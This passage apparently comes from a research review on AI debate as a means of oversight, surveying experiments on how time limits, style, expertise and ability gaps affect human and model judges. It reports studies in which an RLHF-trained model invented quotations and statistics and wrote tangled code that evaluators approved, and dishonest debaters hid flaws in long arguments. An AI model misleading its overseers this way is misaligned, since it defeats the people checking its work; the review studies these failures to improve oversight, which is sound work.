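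Perhaps judges who had more to lose from a mistake were less willing to trust a weak argument. But none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and with 16 judges the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Style may also have influenced the judges. In a survey after the pilot, several said they had chosen the option with more detailed answers, which Parrish and colleagues describe as a potentially misleading pattern.

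### Why the arguments did not help

Judges in the student debates were right 84% of the time without opening the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges in the earlier experiments may have learned more from skimming the text than they could from the arguments, and so gave the arguments little attention. They also point out that their own debates could always go on for another round, which kept pressure on debaters not to lie, and that their judges could ask questions.

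Arguments can still help a judge who has skimmed the source. A judge who is right 70% of the time after skimming has log-odds of about 0.85 for the true answer. If the arguments added independent evidence worth 0.5, accuracy would rise to 79%. The explanation therefore holds only if judges ignored the arguments or lacked the time to take them in.

Lack of time could plausibly explain why the arguments did not help judges in the 90-second experiment. Two arguments and their snippets could run to about 2,200 characters, or some 370 words, which takes roughly a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace. A judge who read all of it would have had no time left to search the story. But the arguments also did not help judges who had five minutes, which would have been enough time to do both.

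The evidence that judges ignored the arguments is weaker. Of 91 judges who answered a survey after the first experiment, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they chose to disregard them, some only after the arguments had misled them. The effect of length also shows that the arguments changed some verdicts. Perhaps they changed about as many for the worse as for the better, which would explain why judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

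The quality of the arguments is also consistent with this. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, and replies averaged 7.9 and 7.1. However, the raters compared each argument with the best one they could think of for the same side, so the scores measure how well the writers did with the side they had rather than how convincing the arguments were.

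An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing judges who have no text with judges who have 90 seconds to read it, and giving the same arguments to half of each group. If skimming made the arguments redundant, they should help judges without the text but do little for those with it. If the arguments cancelled each other out, they should help neither group much. In the pilot of the two-turn experiment, judges made some judgments before they could see the text, both with and without arguments, but the researchers used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit.

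Showing the student debate transcripts to judges who have a few minutes with the story would also be a useful test. If accuracy rose, the weakness of the earlier arguments would be a better explanation than skimming.

### Three minutes to check one answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave hurried readers a single argument and no opponent. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. The model first learned to imitate arguments from the student debates. It was then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained to predict human approval scored its answers. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments from the experiments by Khan and colleagues and the other on votes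 from Chatbot Arena.

Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then evaluated the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after this training. They could see the question, both options, the model's choice and argument, and the entire text. They had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The researchers had already dismissed ten recruits for low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model.

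Evaluators stated how confident they were that the model was right, in steps of 25 points, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

| Source of the reward model's training data | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All evaluations in error, before | All evaluations in error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of QuALITY arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
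| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

Training hardly improved the model's ability to choose the right answer, but people approved its wrong answers far more often afterwards. With the first reward model, evaluators with access to the text were wrong more often than chance. The approval rates for wrong answers come from about 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Both increases in approval are about 0.99 in log-odds, nearly three times the shift that Liu and colleagues got from rewriting speeches.

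### Style or false evidence

Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the evaluators' comments to see what training had changed. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case after training, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with what looked like quotations from the article, including figures for the economic benefits to Britain and Australia. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. The model also picked genuine passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

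The model's reasoning also changed with training. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. Afterwards, it defended the same answer throughout, and its false claims about causes became harder to spot.

Most of these are changes in content. An invented figure is a false claim however it is worded, and a self-contradiction makes an argument worse. The quotation marks and the authoritative tone may have helped, but the experiment did not test them separately, so the increase in log-odds does not measure the effect of presentation.

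Tone alone also doesn't explain the approval figures well. A more confident tone should raise approval of right answers as well as wrong ones. If about half of the model's answers were right both before and after training, the overall approval and error rates imply that approval of right answers rose by only about 2 percentage points with the Chatbot Arena reward model and fell by about 10 with the other. The training seems to have raised approval of wrong answers in particular, probably by removing blunders that used to help people spot them.

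The experiment also doesn't show that the time limit was to blame, because no group had unlimited time. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they didn't become careless. With the whole text and twenty minutes, a patient reader could have found out that a quotation was invented, but we don't know how many would have checked.

A second task in the same study shows how presentation can affect judges by using up their time. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on examples of their own. They approved 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained and 47.9% afterwards. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. The students spent slightly longer on these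 programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds instead of 540).

In the log-odds model, an unreadable layout like this lowers the content evidence *c* that a judge can gather in the time available. It can do this without raising the style term *s*, because judges don't have to like a layout to be misled by it. The same could happen if a debater buried a weak claim in long, dense sentences. A judge with 90 seconds would have to trust the claim or ignore it, while a judge with an afternoon would work through the sentences.

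### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code drastically shortened the stories before passing them to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story at all. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the story.

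Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model and a reward model that could both read the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it was about 50% after the original training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the evaluations with people. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive for models to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary training produces misleading models.

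The original researchers replied in the discussion post *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that they had deliberately withheld the text from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who can't check long documents in a limited time. They also noted that many training systems shorten texts. The original paper mentions neither choice.

The dispute over the training matters less for the question of how people judge, because the evaluators had the complete story and still approved the wrong answers. The flaw in the training even makes the result more relevant to debate. The reward model didn't have the story, so it was a hidden-text judge, and the language model mostly lacked the relevant passages, so it could not earn a high reward by being right. The arguments it learned to write then misled people who did have the story, though they had it for only three minutes.

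### What another round is worth

Neither of the main story experiments hurried its judges. Michael and colleagues let them take as long as they liked over the arguments. Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of judging, which suggests about a quarter of an hour per transcript. So these experiments can't show how well a judge who can't see the text would do with only a minute or two to read a debate. They do offer evidence on the number of rounds.

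In the student debates, the judge decided when to stop, and the scoring rule, log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, put a price on going on. Ignoring the deduction, a calibrated judge with confidence *q* in an answer can expect a score of

*E*(*q*) = *q* log₂(*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

At 90% confidence this comes to −0.469, and at 92% to −0.402. The increase of 0.067 is slightly more than the 0.05 penalty for another round. The table shows how much confidence has to rise to offset the penalty for one more round.

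| Confidence now | Confidence needed after one more round |
|---|---|
| 50% | 63% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

A calibrated judge can't expect another round of debate to make them surer, on average, of the answer they already favour, because if they expected that, they would be surer now. Suppose a judge is 90% confident that Ilse Marrow wanted the ship to miss the moon, rather than that the power cell failed, and knows that another round will leave them 92% confident of one of the two answers. In about 41 debates out of 42, they will still favour the first answer, with 92% confidence. In the remaining one, they will become 92% confident that the power cell failed. The extra round is worth the time because it might change the judge's mind.

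Another round gave judges of student debates more information, on average, than the 0.05 deducted for it. It gave judges much less in the other three settings (student consultancies, and debates and consultancies with GPT-4). Average scores there ranged from −1.16 to −1.24, so these judges would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start, which gives −1. Confident mistakes must have lowered their scores more than the deductions did. Student consultancies lasted four rounds on average, for a deduction of about 0.15, and without it the average score would still have been about −1.09.

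### Stopping after the opening statements

Although judges gave up little by asking for another round, 25% of the wrong verdicts in student debates came after a single round, compared with 8% in consultancies. In those single-round debates, neither side had replied to the other. In another 8% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge switched sides and stopped at once, before either debater could respond to the new reasoning.

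With about 24 wrong verdicts, 25% is only six debates, and some of the judges in those debates might also have been wrong after three rounds. Showing that stopping early caused mistakes would also require knowing how often judges who stopped after one round were right. Comparing short debates with long ones wouldn't show this either, because judges probably continue longer when the question is hard.

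Michael and colleagues suspect that the formula didn't account for the time and effort each round took the judge. Overconfidence could also have led judges to stop early. When judges of student debates gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who is 95% confident expects to lose 0.29 points on average, and so sees little to gain from further rounds. If the real figure is 88%, the expected loss is 0.58 points, and there is twice as much to gain by continuing.

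A polished opening statement could therefore do more harm when the judge controls the length of the debate. For a judge left 99% sure by the opening, another round is worthwhile only if it brings them to 99.7%, so they will stop before the opponent has replied. A debate of fixed length would make them read the reply. The researchers propose making judges wait for at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind. They did not test this rule, or whether more polished openings led judges to stop sooner.

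### More rounds and questions from the judge

However, rounds beyond the second did not help the model judges that Khan and colleagues tested. Those judges could not extend debates on hard questions, so this result is better evidence about the effect of length than a comparison of debates that judges ended themselves. But it applies only to models, which may lose track of a long transcript more easily than people do.

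Letting human judges ask questions did not raise accuracy either. Accuracy was already 88% on finished transcripts, which left little room for improvement. The debaters may also have covered what the judges wanted to know without being asked, or their answers may have added nothing useful.

By contrast, when Michael and colleagues piloted debates that had no input from the judge and ran until both debaters agreed to stop, judges were sometimes left with basic confusions. The debates also often ended too early, because the honest debater had read the story and overestimated how obvious the answer was to someone who hadn't. Khan and colleagues avoided that problem by fixing the length at three rounds. Together, the two studies suggest that the judge's say over when to stop may matter more than being able to ask questions, though the pilot was informal and produced no accuracy figures to compare.

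### A time limit and a change of style in one experiment

None of the experiments above varied both the time limit and the style of the arguments. Wen and colleagues expected people to rely on shortcuts when checking is hard, and cited earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. That earlier work supports the idea that style sways evaluators, but it does not show that more time would have protected them.

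To test this, researchers could reuse the two-by-two design from the beacon example, but give half the judges 90 seconds with the story and the other half as long as they like. If style matters because judges can't check the claims, it should change many verdicts at 90 seconds and few with no limit. Another group without the story would show whether having it for 90 seconds is any better than not having it. As with source access, the researchers would also have to compare the effects in log-odds.

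The pilot of the 90-second experiment could give a rough first look at the effect of time pressure, since it combined three time limits with arguments of different lengths. If judges with 60 seconds favoured longer arguments more than judges with 120 seconds did, time pressure would be a likely reason. But the time limits cover a narrow range.

A proper test would be expensive, mainly because of the unhurried readers. At the rates that Parrish and colleagues paid, a 90-second judgment costs about 43 cents and twenty minutes of reading costs about $5.50. Detecting an effect half the size of the one Liu and colleagues found takes about 1,060 judgments per cell, so the two hurried cells would cost around $900 and the two unhurried ones around $11,600. Having readers answer several questions about each story would lower the cost, but their verdicts would no longer be independent, so the test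 would need more of them.

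## Judges who know the domain

Anyone who reads English can answer the question about Ilse Marrow after twenty minutes with the story, but twenty minutes with a textbook would help someone who has never studied chemistry much less. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured the difference expertise makes with *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

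The non-experts in GPQA had sources and plenty of time but still could not work out most of the answers. If style sways judges who can't see the text because they can't check what the debaters say, it should also sway lay judges of a technical debate, even when they can read every source. Domain experts should be harder to sway. GPQA had no debaters, so it shows how much knowledge helps people find an answer, but not how they respond to a confident speech.

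### Knowledge, belief and practice at debating

Experiments with hidden stories can't test expertise. A judge who has read a thousand science-fiction stories may have a sense of how such stories end, but doesn't know the details of the hidden one. The most useful background knowledge in these experiments is about the questions. Because some of the answers marked as correct were debatable, Michael and colleagues told judges how the writers had produced the questions and asked them to work out which answer the question writer had marked.

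Being skilled at debating is different from knowing the subject. A practised debater who knows nothing about power cells may still notice that a speaker has dodged a rebuttal about the power cell. Most of the student judges had practice at debating.

Prior belief differs from domain knowledge because a person can be sure of something and wrong. In the log-odds model, a prior belief shifts the judge's starting position by a fixed amount, toward the truth or away from it. Domain knowledge also helps the judge assess new claims. Michael and colleagues say they did not test the effect of strong prior views.

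### An irrelevant sentence about the brain

Psychologists have tested how knowledge changes the effect of presentation more directly than anyone working on AI debate. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate from −3 to +3. One of the findings described was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes judging other people's knowledge than judging their own, which only restates the finding.

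Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge. This sentence added a fact that didn't help explain the effect, so it was close to a pure presentation cue. The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The brain sentence raised the ratings that novices and students gave bad explanations, but not the ratings experts gave them. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included the sentence.

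These were three separate experiments, and a significant effect in one group but not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested the difference directly in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. They collected 1,624 ratings online from 430 people at six levels of education, and put the brain information in a separate sentence so that the wording of the explanation itself stayed the same. The brain sentence raised ratings less as expertise rose (*p* < 0.001).

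Their regression works in log-odds, so it gives something close to the weight on style from the worked example. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how much the brain sentence changed the log-odds of a higher rating.

| Level of expertise | People | Effect of the brain sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | +1.0 |
| High school diploma | 124 | +0.7 |
| General university degree | 112 | +0.4 |
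| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | +0.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | −0.2 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | −0.5 |

Replacing a bad explanation with a good one added 0.7 on the same scale, about as much as an irrelevant sentence added for people with a high school diploma. The regression assumes that the effect of the irrelevant sentence changes by the same amount from each education level to the next, so the estimates in individual rows are less certain than the overall trend.

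Because these figures are in log-odds, the trend can't come from the compression of percentages near 100%. It looks like a real change in how much weight people give the cue. However, experts were not significantly better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some experts with years in academia gave two or three points out of three to a mere restatement.

Väth and colleagues cite another experiment in which experts clearly separated good explanations from bad ones, rating them 1.53 and −0.66 on average. So experts can probably tell the two apart, though not reliably.

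The six levels also mix knowledge of neuroscience with general schooling. The youngest participants were 16, and people without a diploma differ from professors in more than what they know about the brain, so part of the trend may reflect age, reading skill or practice with academic prose.

Experts at the top two levels rated explanations lower when they included the brain sentence. They may have taken the padding as a hint that the writer had no better reason to offer. But a good explanation with a pointless sentence in it is still good. In a debate before neuroscientists, an honest speaker could lose votes by adding brain jargon to a sound argument.

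### Failed replications and related effects

Väth and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in a lecture course every year from 2008, and report ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students. Each student rated one explanation of the finding about other people's knowledge, on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding the brain sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad explanation's, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. The neuroscience students in the original experiment had shown a different pattern.

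This may be because the class used only one finding. In the online study, people with similar education rated the same item similarly, and ratings varied about as much from item to item as between good and bad explanations. The classroom results also differed from year to year and stabilized only after about 400 students. A debate experiment with one question and fifty judges could easily give a misleading answer.

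Väth and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found a mild but highly significant influence of neuroscience information on lay people's ratings.

The evidence for an effect of brain images is weaker. A well-known experiment by McCabe and Castel suggested that they make scientific claims more convincing, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (2017) reports that two reviews and several other studies failed to replicate it. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little evidence that such images have an unusual influence. They also argue that an image may persuade people through the information it conveys, in which case it is part of the content. These failures don't count against the findings of Weisberg and colleagues, whose experiments used only words.

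Several experiments that Väth and colleagues cite found that extra length alone does not account for the effect of the brain sentence. Length was a plausible cause because people tend to prefer longer explanations, as *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) notes.

### Length and credentials

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) tested the effect of message length in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They measured how much people could recall about an environmental issue, then gave them a message opposing their position. The message was either concise or wordy, and its arguments were either strong or weak. People who could recall little were more persuaded by the wordy version, while those who could recall a lot responded mainly to the quality of the arguments.

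This is closer to the question about debate judges than the brain sentence is, because any debater can vary the length of an argument. But the study measured what ordinary people happened to remember about an issue, which is far from a specialist's training. The researchers also could not assign that knowledge at random. People who remember more about an issue probably care more about it, and they may have read the message more carefully for that reason.

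In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), mock jurors watched a trial in which an expert witness testified about whether exposure to industrial chemicals had made the plaintiff ill. The witness had either impressive or modest credentials and spoke in either simple language or highly technical language that was hard to follow. Impressive credentials made the witness more persuasive only when the testimony was technical.

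All of these jurors were lay people, so the experiment does not compare them with experts. It suggests that the same people rely on a cue when they can't follow the content and largely ignore it when they can. A debater could exploit this by making an argument harder to understand than it needs to be. When the debaters are two copies of one language model, neither has credentials to display, but one of them could still write like a specialist.

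### Lay judges of unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran debates about real subjects that the judges had not studied. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and lost interest once it concluded that commercial supersonic flight was not viable.

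In the transcript the researchers show, the debater for the true statement mentions Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The opponent replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who remembers Concorde can dismiss this reply however certain it sounds, but one who has never heard of it has only two conflicting, confident statements to go on. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so judges who didn't know about Concorde weren't allowed to check.

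The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from 92 of the 507 people in five experiments. Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before a group discussion. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than the sixteen-point gain in the smallest group, which started below chance.

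Before the debate, each participant also stated a general belief about the topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist at all.

| Protocol and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

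Accuracy improved most among people who started with a mistaken belief, but they also had the most room to improve. If debate had only confused people, this group's accuracy would still have risen towards 50%, but the accuracy of people who started with a correct belief would have fallen. Both groups improved, so debate probably did more than confuse them. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and only four switched away from it.

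Consultancy changed more minds, but in both directions. About 20% of those judges moved to the right answer and 22.5% to the wrong one, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. If half of the consultants were honest, 49% accuracy means that people believed dishonest consultants about as often as honest ones. People had done considerably better in the student consultancies about hidden stories. This consultant was Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than any in those experiments, so lack of knowledge may not be the only reason for the lower accuracy.

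This pattern could result from a manner that persuades people regardless of the facts, or from plausible false claims that a lay judge can't check. The statements themselves probably contributed little to it, because Carro and colleagues had matched them for detail and approximate length.

They did run a test that could help show whether judges learn from a debate. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. A judge who had learned something about supersonic flight should do better on that question than one who had only liked one of the speeches. Accuracy was 58.4%, but the confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the result could be chance. Even a clear gain might have come from judges adopting the favoured debater's general view of the topic.

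Adding more lay judges helped a little. Groups of three, with votes weighted by confidence, were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, whereas pooled verdicts on hidden stories had been right at least 95% of the time. Lay judges of real science may share the same misconception, which voting can't correct.

### Model judges who knew most of the answers

The training data for the model judges in the same study probably included many of the facts. Without any debate, these models were right far more often than the human judges, so they are the closest these experiments come to knowledgeable judges. The table shows the results for models that had no instructions about what to believe.

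| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma, a small open model, began with a fair amount of knowledge and ended at about the level of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6 points after debate, which could be chance (*p* = 0.068), and 8 points after consultancy (*p* = 0.041).

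Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. A judge who already knows the answer gains little from the honest debater, and the dishonest one can still mislead the judge. A model can apparently abandon a fact it knows when another model argues against it. Models may differ from people in this respect, because the training of many models encourages them to agree with whoever is writing to them.

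The researchers also instructed models to hold a correct or a mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a mistaken belief was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it. But the researchers told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if it met strong reasons, so it may have been playing a stubborn character. These results are therefore weak evidence about a judge who really lacks knowledge.

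### Firm views about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which most people already had opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Specialists had checked the claims against the scientific literature, and one claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In 448 sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, and in another 448 one copy acted as a consultant. The judge could ask questions in both.

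Before hearing arguments, judges with mainstream views were right 64% of the time in debate sessions and sceptics 62%. A judge's general outlook on the pandemic therefore barely predicted how well they judged specific claims. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may reject a true statement that cloth masks work poorly, because it sounds like an attack on masks.

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for sceptics, compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. They differ mainly because consultancy lowered accuracy from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group and raised it from 59% to 64% among sceptics.

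In the session counts, sceptics believed dishonest consultants 53% of the time, compared with 71% for people with mainstream views. The gap was smaller for honest consultants, at 82% compared with 86%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust an AI adviser, which protects them when the adviser is wrong. But Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups after consultancy once they allowed for repeated judgments by the same person (*p* = 0.11).

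Having two speakers made more difference to judges who were unsure of their answer. Among those who started with the right answer but less than 40% confidence, 41% gave it up after consultancy and only 12% after debate.

Two language models labelled the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Pointing to conflicting evidence was the most common, found in about two thirds of the debates, while emotional stories and attempts to build rapport were rare. The debaters' instructions had asked for cited evidence. The labels do not show what convinced the judges, because nobody rewrote the same argument in a plainer or more emotional form to compare the effect.

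Rahman and colleagues tested claims about the climate only with model judges, so their study has no human comparison on that subject. On both subjects they varied which side spoke first, a presentation cue in a narrow sense. The order affected GPT-4o more than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Neither this study nor the one by Carro and colleagues varied the style of the speeches for human judges, and neither included domain experts.

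### Physics arguments that nobody could check

An earlier project by Barnes and Christiano shows a limit to what an expert judge could do. In *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics than they did. The debaters could narrow the dispute step by step, as in the thought experiment about the long mathematical proof.

This stopped working when a dishonest debater built an argument with so many steps that nobody could find the flaw. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step was false. If one step in 100 is false and the honest debater has to pick a step to challenge at random, the judge will examine a sound step 99 times out of 100, and the dishonest debater will seem to have passed the test.

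A lay judge might also take the length of such an argument as a sign of thorough work, so the length would act as a presentation cue as well as hide the mistake. A physicist would be less impressed by length, but knowing physics would help them little if each step they looked at was correct. Carro and colleagues mention a 2025 protocol that aims to reduce this problem by changing the rules of the debate.

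### Where experts are swayed too

An expert is a lay person in most fields. The people who scored 34% on GPQA were highly educated, but their education helped them little outside their own subject. If a debate about a drug trial depends on a point of statistics, a doctor judging it may have to decide that point by how the debaters sound.

A little knowledge of a subject may not protect judges from the effect of presentation. The students in the original experiment on neuroscience explanations were taking a class on neuroscience and still preferred bad explanations that included brain science to bad ones that didn't. They could recognise the terms but perhaps didn't know enough to see that the terms explained nothing.

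Väth and colleagues cite research that found experts tend to overestimate how much they know, even within their own field. They offer this as a reason some experts in their study rated restatements so highly. An overconfident specialist may also end a debate too early.

Technical language doesn't always win over lay people. Väth and colleagues cite research on vaccine communication in which clear, simple information worked better than technical wording. Jargon can make an argument look scientific to some readers but put others off.

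The psychology experiments give fairly good evidence that irrelevant neuroscience influences people less when they know the subject, and older and more limited evidence that the same is true of a message's length. The experiments do not cover confidence or formatting, and their participants rated single messages instead of choosing between opponents. In a debate, an opponent who knows the subject could tell a lay judge that the sentence about the frontal lobe explains nothing, which might remove much of the advantage that experts have over lay judges.

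### The same debate before experts and lay people

Asking doctors and patients to rate the same chatbot answers would not be enough to show whether expertise makes judges less swayed by style. If the doctors preferred shorter answers, it could be because the longer ones contained more mistakes, which only the doctors noticed.

The two-by-two design from the beacon example would avoid this problem, with lay judges and experts in place of hidden-text and informed judges. The number of experts needed depends on how they react to jargon. Suppose a sentence of jargon adds 0.7 to a side's log-odds among lay judges and subtracts 0.4 among experts, roughly as in the online ratings. Moving the jargon from the true side to the false side then lowers the log-odds of the true answer by 1.4 among lay judges and raises them by 0.8 among experts, a difference of 2.2. With accuracy near 50%, about 26 independent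 judgments per cell would be enough to detect this difference.

The experiment would be much harder if experts responded to style in the same direction as lay judges but half as strongly. With a style weight of 0.35 for lay judges and 0.175 for experts, it would need about 1,020 judgments per cell, half of them from specialists. The largest group of experts in the studies above had 84 people. In a group that size, each expert would have to judge about 24 debates, all within their own field.

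## Judges who are less able but equally informed

In a debate about a computer program, the judge can see the task, the program and both sides' arguments, and could in principle work through the code line by line. If the judge still gets the answer wrong, missing information isn't the cause. Debates with this ability gap, where the judge is less able than the debaters but equally informed, can help test whether judges depend on the speakers only when they can't see the source.

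Nearly all the evidence comes from language models acting as judges, because researchers can easily pair a weak judge with stronger debaters.

### Three set-ups and their baselines

Khan and colleagues distinguish three ways to set up a debate, each with its own standard of comparison.

| Set-up | Example | What debate has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, but the judge can't see the story | Consultancy |
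| Ability gap | GPT-4-Turbo debates and GPT-3.5-Turbo judges, with nothing hidden | The weaker judge answering alone |
| Neither | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, with nothing hidden | The same model answering alone |

A judge who can't see the story can do little more than guess, so almost any help looks impressive. Testing whether two opposing debaters help more than one adviser is more informative. A judge who can see the whole story could answer the question alone, so a debate is only worth having if the judge does better with it than without it.

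A misleading speech can also do more harm to a judge that is accurate without a debate. The hidden-text model judge scored 48% alone, so a misleading speech could hardly make it worse, but a judge that is right 85% of the time alone can become much less accurate.

Khan and colleagues first tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, before they settled on the QuALITY stories. When Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it did no better than it did answering alone. When GPT-4 filled every role, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten datasets. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

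The researchers suspected that the weaker judge could not weigh arguments well enough. The debaters were also a problem. On many datasets, a debater assigned to the wrong answer tended to concede, which makes the judge's task easier and should have made debate look more effective than it was. On GPQA, a set of specialist science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively for either side.

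### An objection on LessWrong

When Khan and colleagues announced their paper on LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter objected that the abstract overstated the result. Khan and colleagues wrote there that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions, but did not mention that the debaters had information that otherwise similar judges lacked. The commenter considered hidden-passage debate a narrow case that might work quite differently from the cases that will matter later, and had heard of negative results on other tasks.

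Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, agreed that other domains needed testing and promised to qualify the abstract. The published version limits the claim to "the QuALITY comprehension task". He also confirmed that the early attempts without hidden text had failed, and pointed to the appendix that describes them.

The objection is strong because a debate about a hidden story both gives the judge evidence and helps the judge weigh it. A judge who already has all the evidence needs only help weighing it. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from giving judges evidence they lacked.

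The commenter guessed that debates without hidden text had not helped because the models were not yet capable enough, and did not conclude that such debates can't work. If the guess is right, these debates should have begun to help as models improved.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

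The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without any article. The last column covers the five tasks that used only text.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

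Only one judge gained from debate when judges had the same information as the debaters, and its *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because it is the lowest of four. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, there was no significant difference. When a question came with an article, every judge did best by reading it directly.

Debate beat consultancy on the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy with assigned answers a weak baseline. When they also let the consultant choose its own answer, judges believed it about equally often whether the answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

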